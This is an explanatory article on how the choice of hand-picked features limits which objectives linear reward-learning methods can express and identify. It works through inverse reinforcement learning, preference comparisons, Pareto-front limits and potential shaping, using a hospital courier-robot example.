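# How the Choice of Features Limits Which Objectives Can Be Learned

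## How does a program infer an objective from features a designer chose?

Reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what a person wants from what the person does or chooses. Engineers turned to it because objectives are hard to write down. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses driving as an example. A good driver keeps a safe distance, stays off the kerb and well away from pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, doesn't change lanes too often, and may slightly prefer the middle lane. A formal objective needs a number for each of these. Although Abbeel and Ng could both drive, they did not think they could choose the numbers with confidence. In practice, engineers often adjusted such numbers by hand until the behaviour looked right.

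Many reward-learning methods work in two steps. A designer picks a short list of measurable quantities that a person might care about, and a program then estimates from data how much each one matters to them. This approach is more than twenty years old and still in use. Two robotics papers from October 2026, *Asking Smarter Questions* and *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, both start from it.

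### The linear reward model

A state describes the situation at one moment, such as where a robot is and what is around it. In each state the agent takes an action, which leads to the next state, possibly with some randomness. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A reward is a number attached to each state, higher for better states, and the agent aims to collect as much reward as possible over time.

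A feature is a number computed from a state or a course of action, such as minutes taken. Write φ(s) for the list of all k features in state s. The linear reward model assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

r(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

The list of weights w is the weight vector. The designer supplies φ, and the program has to find w.

The assumption has a consequence on which nearly everything else here depends. Call the expected total reward of a policy π its value. Most work multiplies the reward at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is a number a little below 1, so that later rewards count for less. The weights are constants, so they come out of the expectation:

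value of π = E[Σ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ)] = w·E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)] = w·μ(π)

The vector μ(π) lists the feature expectations of a policy π, which are the expected discounted totals of each feature when the agent follows π. Two policies with the same feature expectations have the same value under every weight vector w, no matter how different their behavior looks.

A small example makes this concrete. A courier robot carries samples between two wards of a hospital and has three routes. The designer has chosen two features, the minutes a trip takes and the metres it covers close to patients. The reward is −a·minutes − b·metres, so the weight vector is (−a, −b), and a and b are the costs of a minute and of a metre. Trips are short enough to ignore discounting. With a = 2 and b = 1, a minute costs as much as two metres near patients:

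| Route | Minutes | Metres close to patients | Reward when a = 2, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 8 | −4 − 8 = −12 |
| B | 5 | 5 | −10 − 5 = −15 |
| C | 6 | 2 | −12 − 2 = −14 |

The quick route A comes out best. With the two costs swapped, C is best at −10 and A is worst at −18.

Suppose the robot tosses a coin before each trip to choose between A and C. Its feature expectations are (4, 5) and its value is −13, halfway between the values of A and C. A new corridor that always took 4 minutes and passed 5 metres of patients would also have a value of −13. No choice of a and b can give the corridor and the coin toss different values, even if the nurses hate not knowing which way the robot will come.

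If only the feature totals matter, a program can learn from comparisons of totals that no robot has ever produced. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, a September 2026 paper, uses this approach. It first chooses a small set of features and a plausible range for each, then draws feature values at random from those ranges to represent imagined trajectories. A person or a language model chooses which trajectory is better. The program infers the weights from these choices, without a simulator.

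### Learning from demonstrations

Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for a policy that earns a lot of a given reward, while inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward that would account for observed behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out the set of all rewards under which a given policy is optimal. The set is large and always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, because every policy is optimal under it. To choose among these rewards, they used a heuristic that prefers one under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. When rewards are linear, a standard linear program can find one that does this.

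Abbeel and Ng found a way to do without the true reward. Suppose the learner's policy π has nearly the same feature expectations as the expert's. Then, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

|w·μ(π) − w·μ(expert)| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖μ(π) − μ(expert)‖

If w has length at most 1 and the two vectors of feature expectations lie within ε of each other, the two values also differ by at most ε. This holds for every such w, including the unknown one. So the learner only has to match the expert's feature expectations, which it can estimate by averaging over demonstrations. (Abbeel and Ng take all features to lie between 0 and 1 and the absolute weights to sum to at most 1, which is an assumption about units in disguise.)

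Abbeel and Ng's algorithm begins with an arbitrary policy. It looks for the weight vector, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection, and repeats until the widest margin drops below ε. Some mixture of the collected policies then matches the expert to within ε. The weights are a by-product, and Abbeel and Ng state explicitly that they need not be the expert's.

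Suppose a porter in the hospital makes the delivery ten times, taking route A eight times and routes B and C once each. The averages are 2.7 minutes and 7.1 metres. A robot with those averages does exactly as well as the porter for any a and b.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, objected that feature matching leaves too much open. Many weight vectors can make the same policy optimal, and many different policies, or mixtures of policies, can have the same feature expectations. The method gave no reason to prefer one over another. Their answer was to choose, among all probability distributions over paths that match the expert's averages, the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the one that is otherwise as noncommittal as possible. When actions have predictable results, that distribution has a simple form:

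P(path) = exp(w·φ(path)) / Z

Here φ(path) is the feature total along the path, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by e, about 2.72. Fitting w means making the demonstrated paths as probable as possible. The slope of their average log-probability with respect to w is the expert's average feature totals minus the model's, so the two are equal at the best fit and the Abbeel–Ng guarantee still applies.

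To match the porter's ten trips, the model has to give A eight times the probability of B and eight times that of C, so A's reward must exceed each of theirs by ln 8, about 2.08. Solving 3a − 3b = 2.08 and 4a − 6b = 2.08 gives a ≈ 1.04 and b ≈ 0.35. On this evidence, a minute counts three times as much as a metre to the porter. But ten trips is a small sample. A porter with a = 2 and b = 1 who chose in the same noisy way would produce the same tally about one time in nine.

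A later version of the method, maximum causal entropy, became the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning, according to *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022).

### Learning from comparisons

Some tasks are hard to demonstrate. Few people can steer a robot arm with many joints smoothly, and people shouldn't have to perform an aggressive driving manoeuvre to show what they think of it. People also struggle to give a trajectory a numerical score. For these reasons, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, showed people two trajectories at a time and asked which they preferred.

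To learn from the answers, a program needs a model of how they depend on the reward. The usual one goes back to a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. In the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a person prefers option 1 to option 2 is a logistic function of the difference in reward:

P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r₁ − r₂)))

The rationality parameter β says how reliably the person picks the option with the higher reward. At β = 0 every answer is a coin toss. As β grows, the better option wins almost every time. Take the courier with a = 2, b = 1 and β = 1. Someone comparing A with C, a gap of 2, chooses A 88% of the time. The gap of 1 between C and B gives 73% for C. With β at 0.1, A beats C only 55% of the time. (Conventions differ: *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) uses the same letter for a temperature, which is 1/β in the notation here.)

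For a linear reward, the exponent is β times w·(φ₁ − φ₂), so only the product of β and w affects predictions. Comparisons alone therefore cannot determine β, and the common practice, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), is to set it to 1. The choice of β matters more when a program combines several kinds of evidence, because people may be careful in one and careless in another. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that setting β too high is particularly harmful, because the program then treats a person's mistakes as deliberate choices and distorts the reward to fit them. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes the standard approach to training language models on people's choices between pairs of answers, which uses one fixed β for all the feedback, and proposes varying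 β instead.

The formula for learning from comparisons resembles the maximum-entropy formula for learning from demonstrations. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) explains that both describe a noisy choice from a set of options, in which an option's probability is proportional to exp(β·reward). In a comparison, the set is the two options the person is shown. A person giving a demonstration chooses from every trajectory they could have produced, so the program has to guess what was in the set, and a wrong guess makes the inference less accurate.

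When β is very large, each choice implies that the chosen option has at least as much reward as the others. For the courier, a firm preference for A over C means that 2a + 8b is less than 6a + 2b, or a > 1.5b. A firm preference for C over B means that a < 3b. Together, these two answers place a/b between 1.5 and 3. If a perfectly reliable courier instead demonstrates A, that one trip gives two comparisons, showing that A beats both B and C. But no number of such trips would show how B ranks against C, so they would never establish the upper limit of 3.

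This is a simplified version of a practical trade-off. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) used both demonstrations and comparisons in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, noting that good demonstrations are hard to get in robotics, while comparisons are easy to answer but carry very little information each.

### Why designers pick the features by hand

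Designers choose features by hand, rather than having a neural network work from raw sensor data, mainly because the program then needs less data to infer the objective. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) describes someone showing a household robot how to carry a cup without passing over a laptop. If a network is given only raw states, many objectives are consistent with one demonstration. The person may have wanted the cup upright, for example, or may just like curved paths. Ruling these out takes a lot of varied data. If distance to the laptop is already on a short list of features, far fewer objectives fit the demonstration.

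In Abbeel and Ng's analysis, the number of demonstrations that suffices grows roughly as k log k, where k is the number of features, and does not depend on the number of states. They tested the method on grids of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions, with one feature per region to mark whether the agent was in it. This reduces a reward over 16,384 cells to 64 weights. The program needed only a few demonstrations to get close to the expert's performance, far fewer than methods that copied the expert's actions. It needed even fewer when they also told it which regions had any reward.

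A second advantage is that people can read the learned weights. In Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator, one of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the program learned weights on 15 features (five for the car's lane or roadside position, ten for the distance to the nearest car in its lane). The weight on collisions was −0.077 for the polite style and +0.234 for the style of hitting as many cars as possible. It was close to zero, at 0.009, for a driver who kept to the middle lane and ignored everyone else, although that driver crashed constantly. These weights are sensible, but they are less trustworthy than they look, because the guarantee covers only the behaviour. For example, the polite driver was supposed to prefer the middle lane to the left one, but the learned weights for the two were almost equal, at 0.0078 and 0.0077.

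Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh over twelve weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles on a network of over 300,000 road segments. They described each route with 22 numbers: miles on each category of road by type, speed and number of lanes, and counts of each kind of turn. The learned weights convert into seconds, so anyone who knows the city can check the time penalty for a left turn against experience. On trips kept back for testing, the predicted route shared 79% of its distance with the one the driver took, against 72% for a model that picked the fastest route. This modest gain suggests that the drivers cared about something besides speed and that the 22 features captured part of it.

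Hand-picked features also let a reward transfer to new settings. Weights on road types learned in one city at least make sense in another, and *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) counts this transfer among the advantages of features, even though it argues for replacing linear sums with neural networks. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) still defends the linear form, using Ng and Russell's argument that it keeps the computation feasible and that a designer who needs a nonlinear relationship can build it into a feature.

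That makes the designer's job hard. Bobu and colleagues consider it impossible, for most real tasks, to list in advance everything that might matter, so they have people teach the robot features one at a time. Most of the methods above take the list as given. Which objectives can a weighted sum of the listed features express, and which can't it express with any weights? When the list is adequate, do the data determine the weights? When they don't, or when the list omits something the person cares about, in which direction are the estimates wrong?

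## Which objectives can a fixed set of features express?

### The span of a feature set

Once a designer has fixed the features, the program can only learn rewards of the form w·φ(s), where w is a weight vector. The set of all such rewards is the span of the features. In a problem with n states, a reward is a list of n numbers, or a point in n-dimensional space, and the span of k features has at most k dimensions. More data can change which reward in the span the program learns, but it can't lead the program to a reward outside the span.

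Two states with the same features get the same reward whatever the weights, so a poor choice of features can make the best and worst policies impossible for the learner to tell apart. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) gives an example. An agent starts in a random cell in a row of five, where the true reward rises evenly from −1 at the left end to 1 at the right. The learner has a single feature, which is 1 in the middle cell and 0 elsewhere. The best policy heads right and then moves back and forth between the two rightmost cells. The worst policy is its mirror image. Both spend the same time in the middle cell on average, so every weight gives them the same value.

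Different lists of features can have the same span. Suppose the courier's designer records u = minutes + metres and v = metres, in place of minutes and metres. The old reward, −2·minutes − metres, becomes −2u + v, and route A still gets −20 + 8 = −12. In general, if M is an invertible matrix and the designer replaces φ with Mφ, the weights (Mᵀ)⁻¹w reproduce the old reward exactly. The weights themselves can look quite different. Here the weight on metres has turned positive, although the nurses mind metres near patients as much as ever. (A method that favours small weights may end up with different rewards from the two lists, but it chooses from the same set.)

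An irreversible change to the features can shrink their span. If the designer records only the sum of minutes and metres, A and B both come to 10, so no weight on that sum can rank one above the other.

### The shape of achievable behaviour

What a reward leads to also depends on what the agent is able to do. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, describe each policy by its occupancy measure d(s, a), the discounted share of time that the agent spends taking action a in state s. These shares can't be negative, and they have to balance. For every state s′,

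Σₐ d(s′, a) = (1 − γ)·p₀(s′) + γ·Σₛ,ₐ P(s′ | s, a)·d(s, a)

where p₀(s′) is the chance of starting in s′ and P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a leads there from s. In words, all the time spent in a state comes either from starting there or from moving there. These conditions are linear, so with finitely many states and actions the possible occupancy measures fill a polytope, which is the counterpart of a polygon in more dimensions.

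Feature expectations are weighted sums of these shares: μ(π) = Σ d(s, a)·φ(s) / (1 − γ). The set of achievable feature expectations is therefore a linear projection of the occupancy polytope, so it is also a polytope. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024) proves the equivalent result for problems with several separate rewards, and shows that every corner comes from a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in a given state.

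Every other achievable point is a mixture of corners. Abbeel and Ng produce a mixture by drawing one policy at random at the start and following it throughout. With k features, mixing k + 1 policies is always enough. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that, when an agent minimises a long-run average cost, a policy can reach any point on an edge between two neighbouring optimal corners by randomising in only one state.

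The courier's achievable set is a triangle with corners A (2, 8), B (5, 5) and C (6, 2), where the first coordinate is minutes and the second is metres.

### Which weights select which behaviour

A linear reward gives the same value to all points on a line at right angles to w (or a plane, if there are three features). The best policies correspond to the last points this line touches as it slides across the polytope in the direction of w. These points form a face, usually a single corner but sometimes an edge or something larger. For the courier, A is better than C when b/a is below 2/3, and C is better when it is above. At exactly 2/3, for instance with a = 3 and b = 2, both routes have a value of −22, as does every mixture of the two.

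Under a linear reward, then, a mixture can tie for best but can never be the only best choice. A hospital might want the robot to choose at random between A and C, so that patients on both routes share the disturbance. No weights on minutes and metres make that strictly better than both fixed choices, always taking A and always taking C.

The same geometry also shows which weights make a given policy optimal. A policy π is optimal under w if w·μ(π) ≥ w·μ(π′) for every other policy π′. Each inequality allows half of the space of weights, with a boundary that passes through zero. The weights that satisfy every inequality form a cone, so multiplying one of these weight vectors by a positive number, or adding two of them together, gives another that satisfies them all. Kim and colleagues call this the normal cone of the polytope at μ(π).

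Ng and Russell's original condition has this form, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* sets out. Label the actions so that the observed policy takes action 1 in every state, and write Pₐ for the matrix of transition probabilities under action a. The policy is optimal exactly when the list of rewards R satisfies

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a

The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R gives the value of each state under the policy. So the condition requires that switching to another action for one step never leads, on average, to more valuable states. If R is a weighted sum of features with weights w, each row of the condition becomes a linear inequality in w.

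The courier's three cones look like this:

| Best route | Condition on the costs a and b | Example | Rewards of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | a > 1.5b and a > b | a = 2, b = 1 | −12, −15, −14 |
| B | 3b < a < b | a = −2, b = −1 | 12, 15, 14 |
| C | a < 1.5b and a < 3b | a = 1, b = 2 | −18, −15, −10 |

A person's average behaviour rarely falls on a corner. The porter's ten trips averaged 2.7 minutes and 7.1 metres, which is strictly inside the triangle, so the only weights that make it optimal are a = b = 0. A program can handle this with a model of noisy choice, as maximum entropy does, or with an explicit allowance for error. *Learning Safe Policies with Expert Guidance* (2018) takes the second approach. It keeps every w under which the expert falls short of the best policy by at most ε, and the resulting set is still convex.

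Suppose ε is 1. The costs a = 2 and b = 1 survive because the porter's −12.5 is only 0.5 below the best route. The costs a = 1 and b = 2 don't, because −16.9 is 6.9 below the best route. But a = 0.1 and b = 0.2 express the same trade-off as the rejected costs and survive, because the gap shrinks to 0.69. An allowance therefore rules out little unless the overall size of the weights is fixed. Kim and colleagues fix it by requiring the rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1. They then keep only the rewards that fit every demonstrator's allowance, so adding a demonstrator can only shrink the set or leave it unchanged.

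### Behaviour that no weighting selects

Route B is best only if 3b < a < b, which requires both costs to be negative, so that the reward encourages delay and closeness to patients. B is never best under ordinary penalties, because a coin toss between A and C averages 4 minutes and 5 metres, which matches B on metres and is a minute faster.

Yet no single route beats B on both speed and distance from patients. A is faster but passes closer to them, and C stays farther away but takes longer. An option is Pareto optimal if no alternative is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) distinguishes the Pareto front, which contains all such options, from what it calls the convex hull, which contains only those that are best for some linear weighting. Among the three pure routes, B is on the Pareto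 front but not on the convex hull.

Some behaviour cannot be made optimal even if the weights can be positive or negative. A fourth route that took 4.5 minutes and passed 5 metres of patients would lie inside the triangle formed by the other three, so it would be optimal only if all the weights were zero.

Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, found the same limit in Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test in which a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time it takes to reach it. Their version has ten Pareto-optimal solutions. They trained an agent with each of 11 linear weightings, and the agents found only two of the solutions, the nearest treasure and the farthest. One of the missing solutions has a discounted treasure value of 6.78 and a time penalty of 7.46. A submarine that went to the farthest treasure about one time in three, and otherwise to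 the nearest, would average the same treasure value with a time penalty of only 3.5, so every linear weighting scores one of those two treasures higher than the missing solution.

They also tried Chebyshev weights, which penalise the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point and can in principle favour solutions in the middle. This version found only three solutions, probably because of how it learned or which weights were chosen. A method that used no weights and kept track of all undominated options found nine. In a second environment, with three objectives, linear weights found more solutions than Chebyshev weights did. An algorithm can therefore fail to find the right behaviour for an objective even when that objective can be expressed.

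*Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) states the general limitation that no linear weighting favours a solution in a concave region of the Pareto front. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) raises the same objection to using fixed weights to train language models on several objectives. This seems at first to contradict Li and colleagues, since a convex polytope has no concave regions.

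The two claims concern different sets of policies. If the agent may randomise, mixtures of policies fill every dent. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) explains that mixing policies that are each best for some linear weighting covers the whole Pareto front, whereas a designer who allows only deterministic policies has to keep every undominated one. A neural network with a fixed design can also represent only a restricted set of policies, so dents can reappear there. How much the limitation matters therefore depends largely on whether a mixture is acceptable, and a hospital that wants the same route every day could not use the coin toss in place of B.

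There are also people for whom B is simply the best choice. Suppose someone judges each trip by the larger of its two numbers and wants that kept low. A scores 8, B scores 5 and C scores 6, while the coin toss averages 7. No penalties on minutes and metres express this, but the designer can add a third feature, max(minutes, metres), and give it a weight of −1 and the others 0. The objective is then in the span. (The maximum belongs to the whole trip, so if the robot collects its reward step by step, its state has to include the minutes and metres so far.)

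This repair doesn't work if the goal is instead to keep the larger of the two *averages* low over many trips. By that standard, always taking A scores 8 and always taking C scores 6, but taking A 40% of the time and C the rest brings both averages to 4.4, which is better than always taking either one. Expected reward can't rank the mixture above both A and C, whatever the features, because the expected reward of a mixture always lies between those of its parts.

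*Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2023) uses SER for objectives that apply to expected totals and ESR for those that apply to the outcome of each run. The two are equivalent when the objective is linear.

SER objectives rank policies by their expected totals on k separate rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that if any single reward on states and actions reproduces the whole ranking, then a weighted sum of the k rewards does too.

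Skalse and Abate consider four natural rules: giving some rewards strict priority over others, maximising the worst of several totals, maximising the number of thresholds met, and maximising one total once another is high enough. No single reward can express any of these rules, except in degenerate cases. Skalse and Abate compare the theorem to one by the economist John Harsanyi, who proved in 1955 that if everyone maximises expected utility, and a group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

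In the theorem, a reward expresses an objective only if it ranks all policies correctly, not just if it puts the right one first. Skalse and Abate argue that this is the right test because algorithms seldom reach the optimum in complex environments, so the policy they end up with depends on how the reward ranks the suboptimal ones. They concede that for any deterministic policy, some reward on states and actions makes that policy optimal.

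That concession doesn't extend to a set of policies. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two states and two actions, in which every combination is acceptable except taking the second action in both states. Any reward that makes the three acceptable policies equally good makes the forbidden one equally good too, because if switching to the second action in either state alone doesn't lower the return, switching in both doesn't either. The task becomes expressible if the acceptable policies only have to be better than the forbidden one and don't have to be equally good. A small penalty for the second action in each state is then enough.

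### The case for linear rewards, and its price

Defenders of linear rewards can reply that the problem with route B was in the features, and that max(minutes, metres) solved it. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* takes this defence from Ng and Russell. Its method depends on keeping the weighted sum, because it chooses each question to cut the cone of remaining weights roughly in half, which only makes sense if every answer corresponds to a flat cut. The defence is sound as far as it goes, since any function of the state can serve as a feature, and so "linear" excludes nothing until the features are listed.

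However, the designer has to know which non-linearity to include before seeing the data. The maximum doesn't help if a person ignores the first three metres and resents the rest, or only minds trips of more than five minutes. *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (2012) shows the effect on a robot arm. When the features gave only the position of the arm's tip, no weighted sum of them matched the true reward, and only the paper's non-linear method learned it. A grid of features allowed a weighted sum to match the reward, but two earlier methods still had trouble, one of them because it couldn't generalise across so many dimensions. An approximate match may be good enough, because Abbeel and Ng show that the loss is at most proportional to the largest error in the reward.

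A designer could add every non-linearity that might matter. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a method that builds new features from logical combinations of yes-or-no features. With k yes-or-no features, there are 2ᵏ possible sets of values, and giving each set its own weight makes it possible to express any function of those features. Twenty features would require more than a million weights.

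At the extreme, the designer gives every action in every state its own feature, so the span contains every reward on states and actions. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that each deterministic policy is a corner of the occupancy polytope, so some reward in this span makes that policy the unique best choice. The equivalent for the courier is one feature per route, where a weight of 1 on "took route B" alone is enough to make B the unique best choice.

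Suppose the hospital opens a route D that takes 3 minutes and passes 4 metres of patients. If the features are minutes and metres, with a = 2 and b = 1, D gets −10 without any new data and replaces A as the best route. If each route has its own feature, D's weight can't be learned from earlier trips or comparisons. According to the deep-learning paper, features usually serve to give similar states similar rewards, but having one feature per state provides no information about which states are similar.

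Adding features also increases the number of demonstrations that suffice for learning. Abbeel and Ng estimate that this number grows as k log k, where k is the number of features, so going from 64 regions on their grid to one feature for each of the 16,384 cells multiplies it by several hundred.

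## When do perfect data still leave the weights undetermined?

Suppose the designer's list of features is adequate, meaning that some weighted sum of them equals the person's true reward. Suppose also that the program has an exact description of how the person chooses, as unlimited data would provide. The weights are identifiable if only one weight vector fits that description, apart from differences that don't matter for the purpose at hand. Often many weight vectors fit, and how many depends on the features, the environment, and how the person makes choices.

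### Flawless behaviour

Observing someone who always acts optimally only confines the weights to a cone. If both weights are positive, a courier who always takes route A shows that a > 1.5b. Both a = 2, b = 1 and a = 10, b = 1 satisfy this, and both make A the best route in the present building. But suppose the hospital opens a route E that takes 1 minute and passes 12 metres of patients. With a = 2, E gets −14 and A is still better at −12. With a = 10, E gets −22 and beats A's −28.

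*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) connects this problem to the economist Robert Lucas's criticism of economic forecasting. A model fitted to people's past decisions can fail when a policy changes, because their decisions change with it. Predicting behaviour in a new environment requires knowing the actual reward, but optimal behaviour is also compatible with rewards that explain nothing. If each state has one best action, a reward of 1 for that action and 0 for every other always fits.

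Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that part of this ambiguity is superficial. Adding a constant to the reward of every state, or multiplying all rewards by a positive number, never changes optimal behaviour in any environment. They call this representational unidentifiability. The rest is experimental unidentifiability, which arises when the agent never faced a choice that would distinguish the possible rewards. For example, if an agent in a maze takes a shortest path to cell x that passes through y, it may value y a little or not at all.

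### Noisy behaviour and potential shaping

A program can learn more from someone who makes mistakes, provided that the mistakes follow a known pattern. Cao and colleagues assume that the person maximises expected discounted reward plus a bonus for unpredictability, which is λ times the entropy of the action choice. Here λ plays the role of 1/β. The best policy under this criterion is a softmax, in which better actions are more likely:

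π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / λ), where Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]

V(s) is the value of being in state s, and Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a there and then continuing as usual. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

The program is given π but not V. Cao and colleagues prove that any function v can take the place of V, and that each v gives exactly one reward that produces the observed policy. This is because, with n states and m actions, a reward on states and actions consists of nm numbers, but the policy supplies only n(m − 1) independent numbers, since the probabilities in each state sum to 1. That leaves n numbers undetermined.

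The added term, v(s) − γE[v(s′)], is called potential shaping. Along any path its discounted sum is

v(s₀) − γv(s₁) + γv(s₁) − γ²v(s₂) + … = v(s₀)

because everything after the first term cancels. The total depends only on where the person starts, so it can't affect any choice. The cancellation requires the right transition probabilities, though. If a corridor closes and the program keeps its old table of rewards, the term γE[v(s′)] refers to a building that no longer exists, and a harmless difference between two rewards can become a harmful one.

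Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that the reward is more ambiguous when it may also depend on the next state. Behaviour then depends only on the reward's average over possible next states. Suppose a lift is empty half the time and crowded half the time. Raising the reward for an empty ride by 10 and lowering it for a crowded one by 10 leaves the average, and therefore the behaviour, unchanged until the lift gets busier. If the probabilities change for every action in every state, a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly could make any policy look optimal.

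### The condition for linear rewards

Most shaping terms are of no concern to a program that only considers weighted sums of k features, because they lie outside the span. Suppose that w and w + u both produce the observed softmax policy. Their rewards differ by u·φ(s, a), and by Cao and colleagues' theorem the difference has to be a shaping term:

u·φ(s, a) = v(s) − γE[v(s′)] for some v, in every state and for every action

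The weights are therefore identifiable exactly when u = 0 is the only solution. The features must be linearly independent, since otherwise some non-zero u makes the left side zero everywhere and solves the equation with v = 0. In addition, no non-zero combination of the features can be a shaping term.

A computer can check both requirements at once by finding the rank of a matrix. The matrix has a row for every pair of state and action, a column for each of the k features, and a column for each of the n unknown values of v. The weights are identifiable if the rank is k + n, the number of columns. Since the matrix has nm rows, its rank can be k + n only if k is at most n(m − 1).

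Perfect data determine the weights on the courier's two features. In a single choice among three routes, v adds the same amount to each route, so only differences in reward affect the choice probabilities. The exact probabilities give the reward difference between A and B, which is 3a − 3b, and between A and C, which is 4a − 6b. The two resulting equations have only one solution for a and b.

Perfect data can't determine the weight of a constant feature. If a feature equals 1 everywhere and has weight c, then v = c/(1 − γ) turns it into a shaping term. With γ = 0.9 and c = 5, v is 50 and 50 − 0.9·50 = 5. If the agent can end the task early, however, a constant reward per step affects when to stop, so the feature's zero point matters. Several features can also add up to a constant. Every cell of Abbeel and Ng's grid belonged to exactly one of the 64 regions, so the 64 region features always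 sum to 1. Adding the same amount to all 64 weights would therefore fit perfect data equally well, so the program can learn which regions the expert prefers but not whether the expert likes any of them.

Perfect data also leave the weight undetermined for anything the person can't influence. A porter may hate rain, but if one of the features is "it is raining", any weight on it fits the porter's choices equally well, because no choice of route changes the weather. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) proves the general result for variables that evolve on their own (exogenous variables). If the reward can be any function of states and actions, no number of experts can reveal how much they prefer one value of such a variable to another. A feature such as "metres walked outdoors in the rain" doesn't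 have this problem, because the porter can choose to walk less outdoors.

A feature that depends only on the state can still be identifiable, but the evidence for its weight is indirect. EconIRL's *Reward Projection and Feature Rank*, part of the documentation for a software package that estimates rewards from behaviour, points out that such a feature has the same value for every action, so it creates no immediate difference between them. All the information about its weight comes from the states the actions lead to.

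### A reward for progress

Designers often reward progress towards a goal, and here the ambiguity is easier to miss. Let d(s) be the distance left to the goal in metres, and let the feature be d(s) − γE[d(s′)]. With γ = 0.9, a robot 10 metres from the ward has three options:

| Action | Distance afterwards | Progress feature |
|---|---|---|
| One metre forward | 9 | 10 − 8.1 = 1.9 |
| Stand still | 10 | 10 − 9 = 1.0 |
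| One metre back | 11 | 10 − 9.9 = 0.1 |

The feature is a shaping term with v = d, so its discounted total always equals the starting distance, even though it seems to reward moving forward. A robot that walks straight to the ward collects 10 in total, and so does one that stands still forever, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A person who gives progress a weight of 100 therefore behaves exactly like one who gives it a weight of −100, and no amount of data from that corridor can distinguish the two weights.

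If the designer leaves out the discount and records only the metres gained, d(s) − d(s′), the feature equals the shaping term minus (1 − γ)·d(s′), so it affects behaviour only as a small penalty on the remaining distance. Its weight is identifiable, but with γ = 0.99 the penalty is only a hundredth of the weight, and a finite sample might not reveal it. If the designer then adds the remaining distance d(s′) as a second feature, the weights are undetermined again. The metres gained plus (1 − γ) times the remaining distance equals the shaping term, so changing the two weights in that proportion has no effect on behaviour. An ordinary check for linear dependence would miss this, and each weight would be identifiable if its feature were used alone.

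### How much features help

Cao and colleagues remark that replacing states with features makes fitting easier but doesn't significantly change the problem. That is true if the reward can be any function of the features, but restricting it to a weighted sum changes the problem a lot.

Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024), in *Learning True Objectives*, describe the effect geometrically. They compute the space of reward changes that leave the policy unchanged and intersect it with the span of the features. The intersection is the remaining ambiguity. Their tasks last a fixed number of steps, which already reduces the ambiguity. Near the end, little future reward remains, so comparing early choices with late ones helps separate an action's immediate reward from the value of the state it leads to.

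They tested this on a five-by-five grid with 15 steps. In an open grid, the softmax policy determined the reward of every action in every cell up to a constant, without any features. When a wall forced the agent upwards along the left column, rewards in that column could change without affecting the policy. Next they assumed that the reward depended only on the distances to two landmarks, a burger joint and a charging station, counted in steps along the grid. The policy then determined the two weights exactly for three of the four placements they tried, and up to a constant for the fourth. On this grid, two such distances can combine into a constant only if the landmarks are in opposite corners, where the distances always add up to 8.

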